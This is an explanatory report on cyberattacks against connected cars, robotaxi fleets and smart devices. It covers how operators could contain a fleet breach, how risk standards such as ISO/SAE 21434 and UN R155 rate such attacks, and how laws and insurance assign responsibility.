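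The update was for the telematics unit, which should not be able to stop a car. But FCA US (2025), Jeep's manufacturer, told regulators that incomplete communication with this unit could make the hybrid controller restart while the car was moving. Separating the unit from the driving systems therefore has to protect against missing messages as well as false ones. A robotaxi's driving computer can't be completely separated from outside networks, because it needs updates and advice from remote staff.

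Cars should also keep working when a server fails. After an attack in March, Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution, CT Mirror (2026) reports, and its breath-test locks kept some drivers from starting their cars. The affected locks were those due for calibration, which some drivers in Connecticut need every 25 to 30 days. The company's status log, Intoxalock (2026), shows that the systems resumed on 22 March, about eight days after the attack. If every lock needs calibration every 30 days and the dates are spread evenly, about 27 percent would have come due during the pause.

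On 18 March the company allowed service centres to grant ten more days, except in some states. Drivers whose cars would not start needed a tow to reach a service centre. If the locks had automatically added those ten days when they lost contact with the server, the extension would have covered the whole pause. However, drivers would have taken breath tests on devices overdue for calibration for up to ten days.

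A remote anti-theft system can immobilise cars when it fails. From late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start because of a fault in their satellite-linked alarms, and each alarm unit needed a manual reset, according to SQ Magazine. Nobody has linked the failure to an attack.

### How a hijacked car should stop

If an intruder can command a fleet of robotaxis, stopping the cars protects the passengers but may also cause the traffic jam the attacker wanted. Vivek and colleagues mention security software that stops a car when it detects tampering. An attacker could block streets by triggering that software in many cars, without controlling any of them.

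Engineers call the state after a safe stop a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky state available, which may still be unacceptably dangerous. The operator has four main choices:

| Choice | What still has to work | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | the brakes | quickest, and relies least on the software | blocked lanes and rear-end collisions |
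| Pull over | steering and sensors, for a short time | clears the lane | too little room for many cars |
| Finish the trip | the whole driving system, without the backend | cars leave the road at different times | hijacked software has longer to do harm |
| Degraded driving, such as going slowly to the next exit | most of the driving system | gets the car off a fast road | the car may fail on the way or surprise other drivers |

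The best choice depends on what the intruder controls. If only the dispatch service is affected, the cars can disconnect from it and finish their trips. If someone may have altered the driving software, the cars should stop at once, because any further driving would rely on it. Pulling over is a reasonable compromise when the operator doesn't know what the intruder controls.

Kröger and Brettin consider stopping in a motorway lane so dangerous that staff should usually try to get the car to the shoulder. But the connection could fail on the way, or a fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Their analysis covers private cars, and they warn that a fleet may not find enough space on the shoulder. At 7 metres per car, 100 cars would need 700 metres of shoulder.

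*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. A command that stops every car wherever it is would fail that test. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a small example from 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked access. In Austin in 2026, a single stopped car blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until emergency workers steered the car away by hand.

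According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Waymo has updated its cars since the San Francisco blackout so that they can pull over instead of waiting for remote staff. Waiting can also drain a car's battery. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours.

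If the driving software is still trustworthy, the operator can stop the fleet in groups. In the earlier example, 1,200 cars that stop together block streets for 7,200 car-hours if crews clear 100 an hour. Four groups of 300, stopped three hours apart, would block them for a quarter as long, 1,800 car-hours (4 × 300² / (2 × 100)). But the last group would keep driving for nine hours after the first stops, which is too long if the intruder might still reach those cars.

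Restarting the cars also takes time. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard under which a person must be involved when a car resumes driving, but they found no detailed rules for the restart. If each of 1,000 cars needs five minutes from one of 20 staff, restarting them all takes more than four hours.

### The response, step by step

1. **Detect the breach.** The operator compares the commands that cars carried out with those its staff sent. It should not wait to find out whether the cause is an attack or a fault, because the next steps are the same.
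2. **Cut the command path.** Staff cancel stolen logins and keys and disconnect the affected servers. They need to know beforehand how the cars react, because a fleet that stops whenever it loses the backend would stop here.
3. **Decide whether to stop the fleet.** One person on duty should have the authority to do this, and a written rule for each kind of breach.
4. **Tell the emergency services.** They need the positions of stopped cars and instructions for moving them. Under new California rules, operators must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).
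5. **Restore trusted software.** The operator needs a clean copy that the intruder could not have changed, and new keys if the old ones may have leaked. Restoring too early lets an intruder who still has access break in again.
6. **Retrieve the devices.** Cars that block emergency routes come first. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that robotaxis also block one another, so crews may have to free them in a particular order.
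7. **Disclose what happened.** Owners need to know what an intruder could see or do, and whether they have to act. Legal reporting deadlines may start much earlier in the sequence.

Disclosure also depends on how a company treats the people who find its security flaws. In 2017 DJI promised the researcher Kevin Finisterre $30,000 for reporting exposed customer data. It then offered him a contract that lawyers called unsignable, and it threatened to use an anti-hacking law against him, according to DroneXL (2026). Researchers who expect such treatment may publish a flaw before a fix is ready, or keep it to themselves.

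### Repairs that arrive late or never

How long devices stay exposed depends greatly on whether a flaw is fixed on a server, fixed through dealers or never fixed. The table compares these three cases for 100,000 devices, using invented repair rates.

| Repair | Assumption | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| On the server | every device is safe after two days | 200,000 device-days |
| Through dealers or by post | 5 percent of the remaining devices each week | 14 million device-days |
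| None | owners keep the device for another five years on average | about 180 million device-days |

The Jeep recall used both the manufacturer's servers and its dealers. According to Car Dealership Guy (2025), it covered 24,238 cars, and the manufacturer quickly changed a server setting to prevent further power losses while it worked on a permanent repair. Dealers received notice on 23 October, 13 days after the update, and letters to owners were to follow. The Drive reports that returning to the old software also solved the problem.

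A server can't repair a device that no longer starts. After CrowdStrike withdrew its update, staff had to go to each crashed computer, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. CrowdStrike reported in its *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows computers were back online ten days later. Most of them were in workplaces with technical staff, so household devices would probably take much longer to recover.

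Some makers don't respond to reports of flaws. The researcher Dennis Giese reported a flaw in the app for Dreame's robot vacuums to CISA, and Dreame did not answer the agency's questions, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. The flaw may have been fixed since, but owners have no good way to find out.

If a device that its maker has abandoned works offline, the owner can disconnect it from the internet. Putting it on a separate home network protects the other devices, but not the pictures its camera sends out. Internet providers can block known servers that attackers use to control hacked devices, without touching the devices. A maker that is closing down could send a last update that switches off remote control. If a device can do nothing without its cloud service, the only complete remedy is to replace it, and the owner usually pays.

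### Signs that a response is failing

A city or a customer can often tell that a response is going badly before the company admits it:

- **Outsiders can still get in after the company announces a repair.** DJI's first announcement about the Romo was an example.
- **Emergency calls don't get through.** In Wuhan, a stranded passenger filmed his calls to the number on the car's screen being cut off again and again, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.
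- **The company loses its own phones and website.** This happened to Delta, a Russian alarm company, after an attack in January 2026.
- **The restart date keeps moving.** Intoxalock first paused new installations until 20 March, then until 22 March.
- **The number of stopped devices grows faster than crews can retrieve them.**

The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* reports that Delta's staff had to reach tens of thousands of customers through a social media page, and that restoring backups was slow because the company feared further attacks. Customers complained that they could not unlock their cars, and some said their engines had shut down while they were driving. The Record could not verify these complaints. If they are true, the attack kept people from using their cars, as those in Texas and at Intoxalock did, and also affected moving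 cars.

### A drill with measured results

An operator can test its plan for containing a breach with a command that only makes each car record the time. A small team sends the command from an ordinary staff account at rush hour, without warning the people on duty. City officials should count how many cars it reached, since they would have to deal with the blocked streets in a real breach. A separate exercise with a few empty cars can test stopping and towing.

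| What to measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time until staff notice the command | 10 minutes |
| Time from then until they cut the command path | 5 minutes |
| Cars reached by then | fewer than one group |
| Disconnected cars that park safely without help | 95 percent |
| Time to answer an emergency call | 30 seconds |
| Time to order cars out of a closed area | 2 minutes |
| Time to restore one group from a clean copy | 4 hours |
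| Cars that crews retrieve per hour | enough to clear the road in 6 hours |

The 30-second and two-minute targets come from the California rules. The others are suggestions that each operator would have to adjust to its fleet. Operators should run at least one drill with their usual phones and login system switched off.

The operator can also use the results to decide which safeguard to improve. Suppose the operator allows 1,000 commands an hour, and staff take an hour to notice the test and another half hour to cut the path. An intruder would have reached 1,500 cars. If one in ten needs a crew and the crews retrieve 10 an hour, the last car leaves the road after 15 hours. To reduce that to six hours, the operator could notice and cut off the intruder within 36 minutes, lower the limit to 400 commands an hour, or pay for crews that can retrieve 25 cars an hour.

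## Checking what the law requires and what it leaves out

A drill measures how many cars an intruder could command. Most product laws instead require the manufacturer to look for risks and take reasonable precautions, so a carmaker can comply fully and still control a million cars from one server.

### Type approval for cars

In the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval, an official certificate for a model, before selling it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of that approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Under the text in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an assessor looks for four things:

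- a certificate, valid for at most three years, that the manufacturer has a system for managing cyber risks until the last car of the model leaves the road
- documents that describe the risks, including those from suppliers, and the precautions
- tests on a sample vehicle, mainly of the precautions against high risks
- a report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether the precautions still work

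The regulation's list of threats covers the backend, including staff who abuse their access, intruders who break into servers, and attacks that stop a server the cars rely on. But the tests the authority must run are on a vehicle, so they could easily miss a faulty dealer website like Kia's. No clause limits how many cars one account, server or key can command. The regulation also defines risk as possible harm to "the organization or to an individual", which poorly describes harm to a whole city, such as blocked streets.

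UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates, which authorities reassess at least every three years (NIS Cooperation Group, *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The car must check that an update is genuine, and a failed update must leave the car with working software or in a safe state. The regulation does not require manufacturers to release updates in stages, so a correctly signed but harmful update could still go to every car at once.

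Some products fall outside these rules. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so a company like KARR, whose alarms dealers fit later, cannot. The United States has no type approval; carmakers certify their own cars, and the federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

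### Rating one disabled car, then 10,000

Most carmakers assess risk using the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, set out its steps and its example scores. Here they are for a false command that stops one car:

1. **Asset.** The asset is the car's stop command, which only authorised staff should be able to send.
2. **Threat and damage.** An intruder uses a stolen staff account to send the command, and the car stops in a traffic lane.
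3. **Impact.** The assessor rates the harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) from negligible to severe. A car that no longer drives has lost its main function, so the operational impact is severe.
4. **Feasibility.** The assessor adds up points for the difficulty of the attack. Suppose it takes up to a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), restricted knowledge of the system (3), easily available access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 8, and anything up to 13 counts as highly feasible.
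5. **Risk.** A table combines the two ratings into a value from 1 to 5:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The stop command gets a 5. The company then decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

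Suppose the same account can stop 10,000 cars in one metropolitan area. The risk is still 5, because the attack is no harder and the impact is already at the top of the scale. If better logins raised the difficulty to 25 points, the risk would fall to 2 for one car or 10,000, and the company might accept it. Yet one car that waits an hour for a crew causes one car-hour of blockage. If crews clear 100 cars an hour, 10,000 cars wait an average of 50 hours each and cause 500,000 car-hours of blockage.

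An older European method, EVITA, partly distinguishes between attacks that affect one vehicle and those that affect many. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists its severity classes, which run from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for serious effects on multiple vehicles. For operational harm, one disabled car would score 3, while two cars and 10,000 cars would both score 4. ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers add their own impact categories, so a careful company could add one for traffic, but the standard doesn't require it.

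### Criticism and planned revisions

Jayaratne and colleagues, who simulated the motorway attacks, want assessors to add the effects on the whole road network to the impact rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, criticise the feasibility rating instead. The standard gives three example methods for it. Besides the points system, an assessor can use only the attacker's distance from the car, or a formula from CVSS, a common scale for rating software flaws:

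E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how close the attacker has to get, C on how complex the attack is, P on what access rights it requires, and U on whether a user has to do something. An attack that requires touching the hardware has a V of 0.20, and its other three factors multiply to at most 0.556. E is therefore at most 0.91, which counts as very low feasibility because that rating covers values up to 1.05. The distance method also rates every such attack as very low.

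Breier and Hou point out that a key shared by a whole fleet behind an open maintenance port gets the same rating as a key in a well-tested secure chip. This is a serious flaw for fleets, because an attacker may have to open only one unit to get a key that works on all of them. An attacker can also buy a spare unit and study it for as long as necessary.

The points system has the opposite problem of giving results that can vary too much. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The attack could get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. If its impact was rated major, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4. They propose giving a manufacturer no credit for a chip's resistance until the manufacturer has evidence of it.

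The standard's planned second edition will keep the same scope and refer to other standards for external systems, so the gap at the vehicle's boundary will remain, according to Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025). Krzeszewski expected work to start in 2026 and last more than three years. UN negotiators are discussing approval for separate components and rules for remote operation, according to UNECE's *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). Component approval could help with products like the KARR alarm, but neither proposal would limit how many cars one breach can reach.

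### Household products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the UK's product security regime are binding, while the US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label.

| | EU | UK | US label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reporting from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | April 2024 | approved in March 2024 |
| Default passwords | secure default settings, but no separate ban on shared passwords | no password shared by all units | label links to instructions for changing the password |
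| Updates | free security updates, automatic by default where suitable | no duty to issue them | label links to information on whether they are automatic |
| Support period | at least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter | any length, but the maker must publish it | label links to the end date |

An assessor can check whether a product meets much of the British regime by buying two units, comparing their passwords, and looking up the support period and the contact for reporting flaws. Yarbo's yard robots would fail because they all had the same administrator password. The DJI Romo could pass because its flaw was a missing permission check on DJI's servers, which these checks don't examine.

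The EU law goes further by treating a manufacturer's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function. It also requires products to limit the harm they do to other networks, which is relevant to botnets, but sets no numerical limit. When attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning. This duty also covers products already on sale, whereas the main duties generally apply only to products that reach the market from December 2027.

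Compliance is still weak evidence that a cloud service is secure. Manufacturers can assess most household products themselves, and the Romo was certified despite its missing check. The law excludes cars because Regulation 155 covers them. However, the NIS Cooperation Group notes that the law applies to car components sold separately, except spare parts.

The American label has made little progress. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began investigating its links to China. No labelled products seem to have been on sale by then.

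### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

Security checks on a product do little to stop a supplier from misusing its legitimate access. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together EU governments and agencies, examined 107 risks to connected vehicles and rated foreign government pressure on a supplier among the most serious. A supplier under that pressure could send a harmful change as a normal update and bypass many of the controls that type approval requires. The group recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, but its advice is not binding.

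A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans connected cars with certain software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and with certain communications hardware from model year 2030. It covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software for automated driving. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the US from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there.

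Critics argue that the rule also protects American carmakers from competition and makes cars more expensive. It would not have prevented the flaws at Jeep, Kia or Subaru, because none of them depended on a hostile supplier. It also leaves older cars on the road and excludes vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not apply to the Yutong buses that Ruter tested in Norway. The rule is a reasonable precaution against one kind of attacker, but the remaining suppliers still need limits on the commands they can send to vehicles.

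In December 2025 the FCC added all new foreign-made drone models and critical drone parts to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The new models cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the US. Officials cited the risk that drones could be used for spying, attacks or disruption. DJI objected that the government had not published evidence against it and had not carried out the security audit that Congress had ordered.

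Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can keep selling models the FCC had already approved. In January 2026 the agency exempted some drones and parts, including those with enough American content, until the end of the year. The restriction will therefore reduce foreign manufacturers' reach slowly, as old drones wear out. Police forces and farmers may have to pay more for replacements.

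### Rules for driverless fleets

California adopted the most detailed American rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, after the San Francisco blackout. Companies must now report each car that stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency crews, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. Previously, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

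The definition leaves out cars that wait for advice and then drive on by themselves. More than 96 percent of the 1,593 Waymo stops during the blackout ended that way, so a repeat of that evening would produce only about 63 reports. Yet a ten-minute wait can delay an ambulance just as much whether the car is waiting for advice or for a driver.

The California DMV says companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to any manual override. Officials can also close an area to robotaxis, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These rules should help after an ordinary fault, but a car that has lost contact with the company's servers may never receive the order to leave. Remote assistants must also be able to immobilise a car, so a company needs to limit how many cars an attacker could stop with one assistant's stolen account.

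The assistants need training and a driving licence, but the licence can be foreign, so they can work abroad. The Assembly's account includes no minimum number of assistants per car. In China, guidelines from 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout would have needed 277 people, about four times the number the company reportedly had for its whole fleet, though the two jobs are not identical. China's guidelines also require emergency plans, but these requirements did not prevent the stoppage in Wuhan. More staff would not have helped there if the cars had lost contact with the backend, as one expert suspects.

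Police in California can now report a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer. These notices began on 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), though the Assembly paper gives 1 January. They carry no set penalty, and Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, said in ABC7 News's *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company.

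The DMV's new power to restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours is much stronger. Halving a fleet cuts the total blockage from a mass stop by three quarters, according to the earlier towing formula. However, the DMV would probably use this power only after a company had caused trouble.

US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but not a mass stoppage without a crash. The US had no federal law on the safety of driverless cars as of May 2026, when Gioino reported that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to create one, was still a draft.

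### Who pays when a hacked fleet injures people

The attacker is liable but will rarely be found or able to pay. In the US, an injured person would usually sue the carmaker or operator under state law and try to prove that poor security made the car defective or that the company was negligent. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. New EU rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a security update, and a hacker's involvement does not by itself reduce what the manufacturer owes.

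People stuck in traffic would usually get nothing, because courts rarely award compensation for lost time or income without an injury or damaged property. A company that causes gridlock may therefore bear only a small part of the cost.

Insurers can handle many separate accidents much more easily than one attack on a whole fleet. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100,000 claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and can almost rule out a year above $15 million. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a single breach that causes a $100,000 claim for every car, the average is still $10 million a year, but a year with a breach costs $10 billion.

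Insurers limit this risk by capping the total payment for one event, buying insurance of their own, or excluding some cyberattacks. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. When a policy has a cap, the insured company owes any costs above it. If an attack injured 1,000 people at an average cost of $500,000 and the policy paid at most $200 million, the carmaker would owe the remaining $300 million. If it went bankrupt, some victims might never receive full compensation.
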